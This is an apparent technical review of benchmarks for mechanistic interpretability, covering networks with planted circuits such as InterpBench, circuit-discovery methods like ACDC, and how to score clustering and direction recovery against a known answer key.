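The difference is cross-entropy for tasks with discrete answers and squared error for numerical ones. The first and third terms have a weight of 1, and the weight of the strictness term varies from 0.4 to 10 depending on the task.

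Under the strictness loss, unassigned components can still add something to the output, as long as it is the same for every input in the task.

InterpBench is the collection of networks that Gupta and colleagues trained in this way. They gave the networks up to four heads per layer, where Tracr usually needs one or two, so that some heads would have no role in the algorithm. The original evaluation used 17 networks. Sixteen follow Tracr programs, including `frac_prevs` and others that remove repeated tokens or detect spam keywords. The other network shows that the planted algorithm does not have to be a RASP program. It follows a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification, the name-completion task with John and Mary, that Wang and colleagues had found by hand in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model.

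The collection later grew to 86 networks, with 10 more programs by the same team and 59 from TracrBench. Many of the new programs add little, because they apply one function to each element, such as squaring it or taking its cosine. A single MLP can do that, so there is hardly any circuit to discover.

### Checking the circuit

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 program-based networks until they responded correctly to every swap in the validation data, inside and outside the circuit. They then measured each component's effect, the share of inputs on which swapping its activations changed the output. For components outside the circuit, the median effect was 0 in all 17 networks, and the largest effect was 0.09. Most components inside the circuit had large effects, but in the network that copies its input unchanged, one component listed in the circuit had no effect. With the older, non-strict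 training, many components outside the circuit had substantial effects.

Replacing one component at a time with its average activation gave much the same results as swapping, but replacing it with zeros cast more doubt on the circuits. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing components outside the circuit had a median effect of 0.75. Gupta and colleagues say that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, but also that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable because it can push activations to values the network never produces.

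The usual test of a circuit is harsher because it replaces everything outside the circuit with averages at the same time. On tasks with discrete answers, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100%. The `frac_prevs` network gave no answers within 0.05 of the correct one. About 84% of its answers were within 0.25, a generous margin for a fraction between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues point out that such a large intervention can disrupt any network. The original training had also swapped only one outside component at a time, so others could have acted as backups. For the 69 later networks, they swapped a random half of the outside components together to discourage such backups.

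The answer key is therefore reliable about the effect of changing one component, but less reliable about whether the circuit can perform the task alone. It also covers only whole heads and MLPs. A head has separate parts that determine which positions it attends to and what it copies from them, and the training did not control how the head's work was divided between these parts. Gupta and colleagues therefore counted a whole head as found if a method picked out any of its parts.

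### How natural the networks are

Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with "natural" ones, which learned the same tasks by ordinary training. One comparison used the distribution of weights in the first MLP of a `frac_prevs` network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the natural network's distribution (0 for identical distributions) was 6.87 for Tracr's network and 0.16 for the strictly trained one. The distribution doesn't show how the weights are arranged, so a match is fairly weak evidence that the networks work similarly.

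For the other comparison, they used ACDC, a circuit discovery method, to reject components at various thresholds. They then replaced the rejected components with averages and recorded each network's accuracy. Across five tasks, the accuracy of the strictly trained networks had a correlation of 0.80 with the accuracy of the natural networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr's networks. ACDC also usually found circuits more accurately in Tracr's compiled networks than in the strictly trained ones, which suggests that Tracr's are an easier test.

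The non-strict networks were slightly closer to the natural ones on both measures, at 0.12 and 0.86. Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support any claim. Still, forcing part of a network to have no effect could plausibly make it less natural, because ordinary training has no such requirement. All of these natural networks are tiny and do one task each, so a network can resemble them and still be very different from a language model.

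### How well circuit discovery has done

ACDC was also the first method to be tested this way. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to automate the search that researchers had been doing by hand. ACDC works backwards from the output, replacing the activation on each connection with its value on a "corrupted" input, where the task is absent. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection.

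Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr programs, `frac_prevs` and one that reverses a list. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), roughly the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. ACDC scored 0.679 on the first program and 0.200 on the second. An older method that ranks components by their gradients scored 0.679 and 0.577. Their way of drawing the curves lowers all of these scores somewhat, but 0.200 is still poor. When they replaced activations with zeros instead, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly.

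The difference is probably because these programs use token positions, which are the same in every input. Swapping in position information from another input changes nothing, so ACDC would treat the connections that carry it as useless, even though setting them to zero breaks the program. If so, part of the low score came from a disagreement about what belongs in a circuit.

Conmy and colleagues also used circuits that people had found in real language models, but warned that these were not fully reliable as ground truth. Gupta and colleagues later found that in GPT-2 small, some components outside the published circuit for indirect object identification mattered more than some inside it.

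Gupta and colleagues used InterpBench for a larger comparison of five methods on 16 networks. Besides ACDC, they tested two versions of subnetwork probing, one that learns a mask over components and one that learns a mask over connections. They also tested edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each connection, and a variant that averages gradients at several points between the normal and altered activations. The percentages below show how often a randomly chosen ACDC score is better than a randomly chosen score from the other method, counting ties as half.

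| Compared with ACDC | ACDC scores higher | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Probing over components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| Edge attribution patching, averaged gradients | 56% | 0.10 |
| Probing over connections | 54% | 0.03 |

ACDC clearly beat the first two, which the small 2023 comparison could not establish. The other two were close. Gupta and colleagues conclude that averaged gradients work as well as ACDC on these tasks, but a *p*-value of 0.10 from 16 networks is weak evidence that the two methods are equal.

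The poor result for plain gradients also calls for caution, because the planting procedure may have caused it. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until they made no errors.

### MIB's comparison with language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that locate circuits or variables, and most of it uses four pretrained language models. For those models, Mueller and colleagues can only measure how closely circuits of various sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. They therefore trained another network in the InterpBench style, with a known, planted circuit for indirect object identification, and scored methods by whether they found the right connections.

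The table gives some of the results for that task. Higher numbers are better for the planted network. For GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, a language model from Alibaba, the number is the average gap between the circuits' behaviour and the full model's, so lower is better.

| Method | Planted network (AUROC) | GPT-2 small (gap) | Qwen-2.5 (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
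| Gradient estimate, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Gradient estimate, swapped activations | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Averaged gradients, swapped activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Averaged gradients did well everywhere, but the rankings of the other methods were much less stable. Exact patching, which measures the effect of each connection directly, was the best method on GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores on the planted network. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is so slow, or because effects measured one connection at a time don't predict what happens when many are removed at once. The gradient estimate with average activations came second on the planted network but was about ten times worse than the leading methods on GPT-2 small.

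It is hard to say which column to trust. The planted network is one small example, and recovering the right connections is a different goal from reproducing behaviour. But a method picked by its planted score alone could have been a bad choice for GPT-2.

### What a test without a named task would need

In most of these experiments, researchers specified what to look for by supplying inputs that exercise the program. The decompiler is an exception, but even there each network contains only one program, so a method that groups inputs by mechanism would have nothing to separate.

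*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) shows this limitation. Its method got an AUROC of 1 on four Tracr programs, but there were no negative examples, meaning inputs on which the circuit is idle.

A better test would therefore put several programs in one network. Compiling them side by side with Tracr would not be enough, because every program would run on every input and have its own labelled dimensions. Gupta and colleagues propose training networks that each implement many circuits, and the strictness loss might offer a way to do this. On an input that belongs to one program, swapping the other programs' components should not change the answer. The researcher could also make two programs share a step, such as sorting, and record that in the answer key.

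The method would have to work without the labels or the number of programs. This is hard to arrange because the input has to indicate which program the network should run. If a special token identifies the program, a method can sort the inputs by that token, as it can with the control bits in multitask sparse parity. It might help to make the choice depend on something the network has to compute, such as whether any token in the input is repeated.

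Some of the programs should also do the same job by different steps, so that a method cannot succeed just by recognising the job. Sun and Toneva (2026) did something similar in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, but with each program in separate networks. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two rely on counting. They used the InterpBench technique to train 100 varied networks for each program, all at least 96% accurate.

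The method compares the internal representations of two networks and gives a score near 1 if it cannot distinguish their algorithms. Networks that followed the same program scored high. Pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting program and a counting program averaged 0.01. Since all of the networks do the same job, the method must have detected something about how they do it. It needed no description of the algorithms, but it did need inputs from one chosen task.

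Known programs can also test whether a method explains what the components do, not only where they are. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test AI agents on explaining components.

Methods that split up weights or activations would need a finer answer key than a list of heads and MLPs. Gupta and colleagues suggest assigning variables to subspaces (sets of directions within a component's activations). They left sparse autoencoders out of their evaluation because networks this small, with one task each, have too few features for the results to be informative.

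## Scoring a method's output against the planted set

A discovery method returns unlabeled groups, directions or connections. Researchers must match each one to a planted item before they can count errors, and the score depends heavily on how they do the matching.

### Groups of inputs

Suppose a researcher plants three skills and draws 100 inputs. The method returns three clusters, but it splits the common skill in two and merges the other two skills.

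| Planted skill | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Middling | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Rare | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

Purity is the simplest measure. The researcher labels each cluster with its most frequent skill and counts the inputs that fit their cluster's label:

purity = (30 + 30 + 30) / 100 = 0.90

The method has lost the rare skill, since no cluster has that skill's label, even though this score looks good. Purity also doesn't penalize splitting. As Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* points out, it is 1 if every item gets its own cluster. Purity can't fall below the most common skill's share of the inputs, so a single cluster of all 100 inputs would still score 0.60.

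The adjusted Rand index compares pairs of inputs. A group of *n* inputs contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which gives four counts:

- *T*, pairs that share both a skill and a cluster: 435 + 435 + 435 + 45 = 1,350
- *P*, pairs that share a skill: 1,770 + 435 + 45 = 2,250
- *Q*, pairs that share a cluster: 435 + 435 + 780 = 1,650
- *M*, all pairs: 4,950

If someone filled clusters of the same sizes at random, *T* would average *PQ*/*M* = 750. The index subtracts this chance level and rescales the result, so that chance scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1:

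(*T* − *PQ*/*M*) / ((*P* + *Q*)/2 − *PQ*/*M*) = (1,350 − 750) / (1,950 − 750) = 0.50

The index drops for both the split and the merge, so the score alone can't be used to tell which happened. It also gives rare skills very little weight. *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (Warrens and van der Hoef, 2019) shows that indices of this kind are built from averages over clusters, with weights that grow with the square of cluster size. The rare skill has 10% of the inputs but only 45 of the 2,250 same-skill pairs, or 2%. With the original frequencies of multitask sparse parity, the most common subtask would supply about 80% of these pairs, and the ten most common of the 500 would supply over 99%.

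One-to-one matching pairs each cluster with at most one skill. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing in which clusters and skills share the most inputs. Here it pairs the common skill with one of its halves and the middling skill with the merged cluster. The rare skill is left with the other half of the common one, with which it shares no inputs, so the score is (30 + 30 + 0) / 100 = 0.60. If the numbers of clusters and skills differ, the researcher can add empty clusters or skills to make them equal, according to *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (Fränti, 2026), a review of such measures.

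This score still counts inputs, so common skills dominate it. To count skills equally, the researcher can divide the number of inputs each matched pair shares by the size of the larger of the two, then average the results: (30/60 + 30/40 + 0) / 3 = 0.42. The next table compares the example with three other possible outputs. A skill counts as lost if it is not the most frequent skill in any cluster.

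| Output | Purity | Adjusted Rand | One-to-one | Average per skill | Skills lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common skill split, others merged (the example) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Common skill whole, others merged | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Common skill split, others separate | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Every input alone | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 |

The adjusted Rand index and one-to-one matching both rank the second output above the third, even though the second is missing a skill and the third includes all three. The average per skill ranks the third higher. It is probably the better main score for a method meant to discover skills, though it will be noisy when some skills have only a few inputs.

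Fränti recommends counting the clusters that a method got wrong, because people can understand the result. Normalised mutual information, a popular alternative, measures how much an input's cluster reveals about its skill, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of Fränti's examples it was 0.96 although 18 of 100 clusters were in the wrong place. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) recommends a version of normalised mutual information that corrects for chance over the adjusted Rand index when the true groups are unbalanced and some are small, as they are when planted skills follow a power law.

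### Directions in weights and activations

When a method returns directions, researchers usually compare them with the planted ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Mean max cosine similarity takes the closest match for each of the *G* planted directions **f** among the method's directions **d** and averages the results:

MMCS = (1/*G*) Σ_*g* max_*j* cos(**d**_*j*, **f**_*g*)

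Extra directions can never lower the score, because the formula uses only the best match for each planted direction. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) applied this measure to a toy model of superposition in which each column of a weight matrix should be one mechanism. They allowed 20 components for five columns. Five components matched the columns, the other 15 shrank to almost nothing, and the score was 1.000. The score would have been the same if those 15 had been large and meaningless, so researchers also need to report how many components are too large to ignore.

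Cosine similarity also ignores length. The mean L2 ratio compares lengths by dividing the length of each matched component by the length of its planted column, then averaging the results. A value of 0.9 means the components are 10% too short on average. However, errors in opposite directions cancel, so ratios of 0.8 and 1.2 average to a perfect 1.

The mean correlation coefficient pairs directions one to one, again with the Hungarian algorithm, so no direction can count twice. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define it for two sets of directions **a** and **b** as

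MCC = (1/*n*) × the largest possible Σ |cos(**a**_*i*, **b**_*j*)| over *n* one-to-one pairs

where *n* is the size of the smaller set. The absolute value means that an exactly opposite direction counts as a match.

When the score is divided by the smaller number, surplus directions still don't lower it, and neither do missing ones if the method returns too few. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) built a "perfect oracle" by giving an artificial autoencoder 4,096 of the 16,384 planted directions in SynthSAEBench. It scores 1.0 by construction, although three quarters of the features are missing. Dividing by the larger number would give it 0.25. Such small dictionaries are worth testing because a real model probably has more features than any autoencoder has room for, but the score then measures the quality of what the method found, not how much of the planted set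 it covered.

Averages also don't show how the matches are distributed. A direction halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a method could score 0.71 on both without finding either. The same average could come from a mixture of perfect matches and very poor ones. Reporting the share of planted directions that have a match above a strict threshold, such as 0.95, helps distinguish these cases.

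Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add a uniqueness score to catch duplicates. For each latent (one unit of an autoencoder's dictionary), they find the closest planted feature, then divide the number of distinct features found by the number of latents. If ten latents all track one feature, the score is 0.1. But even a meaningless latent has a closest feature. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, random latents would score nearly 0.9, so a high score means little unless the matches are also close.

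The scoring also covers when each latent is active. Precision is the share of a latent's activations on which its matched feature was present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent was active. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A latent can have exactly the right direction and still score badly on these measures, because a different part of the autoencoder controls when it activates.

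### Circuits and skill frequencies

For circuits, precision is the share of returned connections that belong to the planted circuit, and recall is the share of planted connections that the method returned. Suppose the circuit has 20 connections and a method returns 40, including 18 of those 20. Recall is 18/20 = 0.90, but precision is 18/40 = 0.45.

Precision and recall both depend on how many connections the method returns. An ROC curve removes the need to pick one number by plotting recall against the share of all false connections included, as more of the method's ranked list is accepted. Conmy and colleagues used the area under this curve, the AUROC, to test ACDC. The AUROC can be misleadingly high when the circuit is a small part of the network. If all 20 true connections are in the top 40, the area is at least 0.98, even though half of the top 40 are wrong. Precision at a stated recall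 would show these errors.

A method can also estimate how often each skill comes up. The researcher sorts the clusters by size and plots size against rank on log-log axes. If the *k*th skill has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), the points should form a line with a slope of −(α + 1), which was −1.4 in the original parity experiments.

The slope uses only the sizes of the clusters, so random groups of the right sizes would score perfectly. Splitting common skills and merging rare ones both flatten the line. In the worked example, the planted sizes of 60, 30 and 10 become 40, 30 and 30, and the slope of a line fitted to the three points changes from about −1.6 to −0.3. Three points are far too few for a real estimate, but the bias is in the same direction with more points.

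Michaud, Liu and colleagues tested how accurate the slope is by simulating gradients as noisy points around the centres of 1,000 subtasks. A single curve's slope changed with the number of clusters and the range of ranks used, so they drew curves for many numbers of clusters and measured the outer edge the curves formed together. Even then, the estimated exponent was off by about 0.2. So a measured slope that differs from the predicted one by that much is not evidence against the prediction, and agreement to within 0.2 is fairly weak evidence for it.

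### Choosing the number of clusters or components

Most grouping methods require the number of clusters as an input. Methods that return directions require a dictionary size, and often the number of directions that may be active at once. On a testbed the researcher knows the right values, but supplying them makes the test easier than the real problem. A method set to make three clusters can't make two or thirty, which rules out errors in the number of clusters. The clusters can still be wrong when their number is right. The worked example has three clusters for three skills only because one split and one merge cancelled out.

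Song and colleagues use the term "matched regime" for cases where the dictionary has as many directions as the planted set. In their main synthetic tests of one type of autoencoder, they also set the number of active directions to its true value, and they studied wrong values separately. This number can matter as much as the size of the dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that autoencoders learn incorrect features when the number of active directions is wrong, and that it is too low in most commonly used autoencoders.

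The true number may not be well defined, because a sample can miss some of the planted subtasks and a network can fail to learn others.

A fairer test makes the researcher estimate the number without the planted labels. For clusters, Fränti lists several indexes that work well in practice, including the silhouette, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. For autoencoders, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, tried several signs. One was latents that never activate, which appeared when the dictionary was too large or the pressure towards few active latents was too strong. Another was agreement between separately trained dictionaries of different sizes. Conjecture reasoned that two dictionaries that agree are probably both right, because a dictionary can be wrong in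 many ways but right in only one.

The alternative is to try a wide range of dictionary sizes and publish the score for each. Conjecture found that dictionaries up to eight times the right size still recovered the planted features almost completely. That is encouraging, but part of this tolerance comes from the measure used, mean max cosine similarity. Publishing only the best score doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher has then used the planted features to choose the setting.

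### Null baselines

The null baselines that matter most are these:

- **Random grouping.** The adjusted Rand index has this built in, but purity does not. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) shows that the chance level depends on what "random" means: keeping the cluster sizes, keeping only the number of clusters, or allowing any grouping at all. For a method that returns very uneven clusters, keeping the sizes is the natural choice.
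- **Clustering on the raw inputs.** This is essential for multitask sparse parity, because of the control bits.
- **Grouping by output label.** This gives only two groups on parity, but it could be a strong competitor on language.
- **An untrained network.** The researcher runs the method on a network of the same shape with random weights. On parity, the control bits could let gradients separate the subtasks even here. Only the improvement over this score can reflect something the network learned.
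- **Random directions.** These should match the method's output in number and dimension.

The random-direction baseline depends heavily on the number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 4,096 random directions to a planted one has a cosine of only about 0.13. In two dimensions, the closest of 20 has an average cosine of about 0.98. The smaller toy model that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey used has two-dimensional columns and 20 components, so random directions would score almost as well as its perfect 1.000. Their version with ten-dimensional columns is a better test, and the lengths give a separate check. The synthetic test by Song and colleagues compares 16 directions with 16 planted ones in eight dimensions. Random directions would get a mean correlation coefficient of roughly 0.6 there, and the weaker of their two autoencoders scored 0.63.

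Chanin used several damaged autoencoders as controls. One had random weights, and another had random weights but about the right number of active latents. A third kept its trained directions but shuffled which latent each belonged to. Together with the perfect oracle, they show whether a measure gives low scores to bad autoencoders and high scores to good ones. This check matters because, at some settings, two measures commonly used on language models gave lower scores as training went on.

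### What a full report should contain

For groups of inputs, the full table of planted skills against clusters is the most useful result to publish, since anyone can calculate every measure above from it. For directions, it is the table of cosine similarities, along with the components' lengths and how often each is active. For circuits, it is the ranked list of connections. If these are too large to print, the report should at least give the results for each planted item, the number of planted items missed, the number of surplus items, and the baseline scores.

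It should also say how the researcher sampled the inputs and list everything the method received from the planted set, such as the number of clusters or components and the number active at once.

Randomness enters in at least three places: training the network, running the method, and calculating the score. Repeating only the scoring can make a result look far more certain than it is. Chanin trained four similar autoencoder variants on a language model's activations, with three seeds each. On nine of the measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. Chanin also gives a rule for scoring noise: if five repeated scores of the same autoencoder have a standard deviation of *s*, two single scores should differ by more than about 3.93*s* before anyone treats the difference as real. This threshold doesn't account for variation between training runs.

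Agreement between seeds can't replace the planted set. Song and colleagues propose using the mean correlation coefficient to compare the directions from two runs, and in their matched tests it rose and fell with true recovery. But a method with a consistent bias, such as merging two features that usually appear together, could return the same wrong directions in every run.

Finally, the report should give the range of settings in which the method works. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, an earlier method for splitting up weights, recovered the planted mechanisms in toy models only within a very narrow range of settings. The best score alone would not have shown this, and a researcher working on a real model would have had no planted set to find that range with.

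## Testing methods that group inputs by mechanism

If two inputs depend on the same part of a network, a change to that part should affect both. Most grouping methods therefore measure how the loss on each input responds to changes in the weights, then group inputs with similar responses. Several of these methods have at least partly separated planted skills, but in many of the tests the input alone is enough to identify the required skill.

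### Clustering gradients on sparse parity

Michaud and colleagues call their method Quanta Discovery from Gradients. It has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each input.
2. Scale every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
3. Compare each pair by angular similarity, 1 − arccos(*c*)/π, where *c* is the cosine similarity. This is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.
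4. Apply spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links of different strengths and divides the inputs into a chosen number of groups with weak links between them.

If the network uses the same module on two inputs, the gradients for both should be substantial on that module's weights and close to zero on irrelevant ones. The method puts each input in exactly one group, which suits the monogenic inputs of multitask sparse parity.

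Michaud and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on the original 500 subtasks. They drew 10,000 inputs on which its loss was close to zero, since a network may have no mechanism for an input it can't solve. For each input, they computed gradients for all the weights. The gradients were more similar on average for pairs of inputs from the same subtask than for pairs from different subtasks, so they contain information about the planted skills.

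The cluster sizes were less accurate. Their rank plot should have had a slope of −1.4, but the measured slope was about −1.1. With a slope of −1.4, the tenth-largest cluster is 25 times smaller than the largest, and with −1.1 it is only about 13 times smaller. Michaud and colleagues published the similarities and the slope but no score for how well the clusters matched the subtasks, so it is unclear how many of the 500 skills the method found.

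### Why the slope was too shallow

Michaud and colleagues studied the bias with their simulated gradients for 1,000 subtasks in a space of *d* dimensions. Each subtask had a random centre, and its gradients were scattered around that centre with Gaussian noise of size σ. The most common subtask had 1,000 inputs, and the number of inputs for the others fell off as a power law. They tried several values of *d* and σ and chose *d* = 1,000 and σ = 2 because the resulting curves looked most like those from a language model.

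With this much noise, two gradients from the same subtask have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + σ²) = 0.2, while two from different subtasks have a similarity of 0, give or take about 0.03. That difference is enough to distinguish large groups, but there are few pairs of inputs from which to detect a rare subtask. When the planted exponent is 1, half of the subtasks have only one input each.

The estimated slope rose and fell with the planted exponent, which ranged from 0.8 to 1.5. The error on sparse parity was 0.3, somewhat larger than the simulation's typical 0.2. The Gaussian model shows how noise and clustering can produce this kind of error, but it may not explain all of it. It also leaves out anything specific to parity, such as subtasks that share bits.

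Another possible cause is that the gradient depends on the answer. This is an argument from algebra, and Michaud and colleagues did not test it. With two possible answers,

gradient of loss = ± (probability of the wrong answer) × gradient of (score for 1 − score for 0)

where the sign is negative if the correct answer is 1 and positive if it is 0. In a network with one hidden ReLU layer and inputs made of 0s and 1s, the score-difference gradients for any two inputs have a dot product of at least zero, because every term in it is a product of squares and numbers that can't be negative. Two inputs with the same answer therefore always have an angular similarity of at least 0.5, and two with opposite answers have at most 0.5, whichever subtasks they come from.

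An even and an odd input from one subtask can thus never look more alike than two even inputs from different subtasks. The reported pattern is still possible, because it concerns averages over all pairs. But this limit would push the method to split each subtask in two by its answer. The split would barely change the slope by itself, though it would use twice as many clusters and might force the rare subtasks to merge. Researchers could easily check this by clustering the gradients of the score difference instead of the loss.

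### Correlated losses in modular arithmetic

Adam and colleagues use many small changes to the weights instead of one gradient. Their loss kernel is the covariance of two inputs' losses under these changes:

*K*(*z*, *z*′) = Cov[loss on *z*, loss on *z*′]

A high value means that the same changes tend to raise or lower both losses. The changed weights **w** come from a distribution centred on the trained weights **w***:

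probability of **w** ∝ exp(−β *L*(**w**)) × exp(−γ ‖**w** − **w***‖² / 2)

The first factor favours weights with a low training loss *L*, and the second favours weights close to the trained ones. Adam and colleagues sample from this distribution by taking small, noisy gradient steps.

Adam and colleagues prove that the kernel is zero between two tasks whose mechanisms use entirely separate weights. The training loss is then the sum of one part per task, so the probability above is the product of one factor per task. The two sets of weights therefore vary independently, as do the two tasks' losses, so the losses have zero covariance. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not keep mechanisms in separate weights. Zero covariance also doesn't prove that the weights are separate, because the effects of shared weights could cancel out.

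They trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97 until it made no errors on the training set, then computed the kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each operation. They mapped the inputs with UMAP, which is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. Addition and division formed two well-separated clusters. Covariances between the two operations were narrowly distributed around zero, and those within an operation were much larger.

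A separate analysis placed the inputs along a single axis by how much their losses rose on average when the weights changed. This axis separated the two operations with an AUROC of 0.931. Adam and colleagues gave no score for the clusters on the map.

The map also had a small third cluster that nobody had planted. It contained divisions with a numerator of zero, which would be about 50 of the 10,000 inputs. Zero divided by any other number is zero, so the network may well have learned a shortcut that ignores the second number. A score based on the two planted operations would count this split as a mistake, even if the method had found a real mechanism.

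However, all of these inputs have the same answer, which can mislead the method. In an image classifier, Adam and colleagues found that high correlations between images with the same label were often spurious, because noise in the output weights moved their losses together. They could recover the labels perfectly from an untrained network. For the image maps, they stopped images with the same label from counting as neighbours. They don't mention doing this for the arithmetic map, so the shared answer could have helped create the third cluster. Other divisions with a shared answer did not split off in the same way, which is some evidence for a real shortcut. But the zero cases also share an input token.

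### When the input reveals the group

In both tests, a method could separate the planted groups by following labels in the input. For sparse parity, one line of algebra shows how. (This too is analysis, not an experimental result.) If *W*_*jm* is the weight from input bit *m* to hidden neuron *j*, and δ_*j* is the slope of the loss with respect to that neuron's total input, then

∂*L*/∂*W*_*jm* = δ_*j* *x*_*m*

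which is zero whenever *x*_*m* is 0, as a control bit is on every subtask but its own.

We can also estimate the size of this leak. The dot product of two first-layer gradients is (**δ** · **δ**′)(**x** · **x**′), and the second factor counts the bits that are 1 in both inputs. Two random inputs share about 25 task bits. If they come from the same subtask, they also share a control bit, for a total of about 26. The number of shared task bits has a standard deviation of about 4, so one extra bit is hard to notice in any single pair, but the effect could add up over the thousands of inputs from a common subtask.

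The direct leak is therefore probably too weak to explain a clear difference in similarity. Most of that difference likely comes from **δ** · **δ**′, which depends on the hidden neurons active on both inputs. A trained network has to use the control bit to select the right task bits, so the control bit should affect which neurons are active. If the clusters follow these neurons, they reflect a real property of the network, although two subtasks could activate different neurons and still share part of the parity computation.

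Michaud and colleagues were aware of a similar problem in language models. They left out the gradients of the layers that read in and write out tokens, because these may reflect the input and output more than the computation in between. They could not simply do the same on sparse parity, because a network with one hidden layer has only an input layer and an output layer of weights, and leaving out their gradients would remove almost everything.

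The leak in the arithmetic test is more serious, because each operation has its own tokens and each token has its own embedding, the vector of weights that represents it at the start of the network. Changing the embedding of an addition token does not affect division problems. These embeddings therefore meet the condition for zero covariance by construction, even if both operations use the same attention heads and MLPs. The near-zero covariances still provide weak evidence against heavy sharing, because disturbing important shared weights would tend to raise both losses.

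Besides running the methods on an untrained network, researchers could use several controls to help settle whether the methods follow the mechanism or the label:

- **Remove the weights that leak.** On sparse parity, the researcher can drop the gradients of the control-bit weights, which make up about five sixths of the network, and cluster again. On arithmetic, the researcher can hold the embeddings fixed while changing the other weights.
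- **Give one skill two labels.** Two control bits could select the same three task bits, or addition could have two vocabularies. A method that follows mechanisms should merge the two versions if the network handles them in the same way. The researcher would have to check that by ablation, since the network might learn the skill twice.
- **Hide the label in a combination.** The parity of two control bits could select the subtask, so that neither bit is informative alone.
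- **Test each group's circuit on the other groups.** Rai and colleagues, who group inputs by how much each connection in the network contributes to the output, treat their groups as hypotheses and check them in this way. If two circuits work equally well on both groups, the division was probably superficial.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) tests whether clusters on a small language model follow a token's function or only its identity, a comparison much like giving one skill two labels. Baselines of this kind also matter when the score is very high. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025), gradient clustering achieved an F1 score of 98.7% at identifying which teacher model had written each training example. But different models often have recognisable writing styles, so a method that read only the text might do nearly as well.

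### A skill that no single token marks

Ordinary addition avoids part of this problem because of carrying. In 347 + 285, the tens digit of the answer needs a carry because 7 + 5 is more than 9. No single input token reveals whether a carry is needed. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra used carrying to test POLCA, a method that groups tokens by how the network learned them, in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025).

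They trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers and followed its loss on each of 5,000 answer digits during training. POLCA divides every change in loss among a set of directions in the space of weights. For one training step and one direction **b**, a digit's share is approximately

(slope of the digit's loss along **b**) × (distance the weights moved along **b**)

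Adding up these shares gives a separate learning curve for each digit and direction. POLCA clusters the curves one direction at a time, so a digit that needs several skills can belong to several clusters. The clustering algorithm determines the number of clusters itself and leaves out digits that don't fit any cluster.

Kangaslahti and colleagues used 50 directions in which the loss surface curved sharply at some point in training. They reported the cluster with the highest share of carries:

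| What they clustered | Share with a carry | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each digit's whole loss | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Loss divided among individual weights | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Loss divided among random directions | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Loss divided among the chosen directions (POLCA) | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The comparison mainly covers the tens and hundreds digits. It leaves out clusters dominated by the thousands place, where a carry just means that the answer starts with 1. With random digits, about 47% of tens and hundreds digits need a carry, so clustering the whole loss did hardly better than chance. It did recover each digit's position to a substantial degree, but position is obvious from the input.

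The random directions are a useful null baseline. They reproduced most of POLCA's result, which suggests that dividing up the loss matters more than choosing the directions carefully. However, their recall was lower, and they rarely revealed skills that the network learned late in training.

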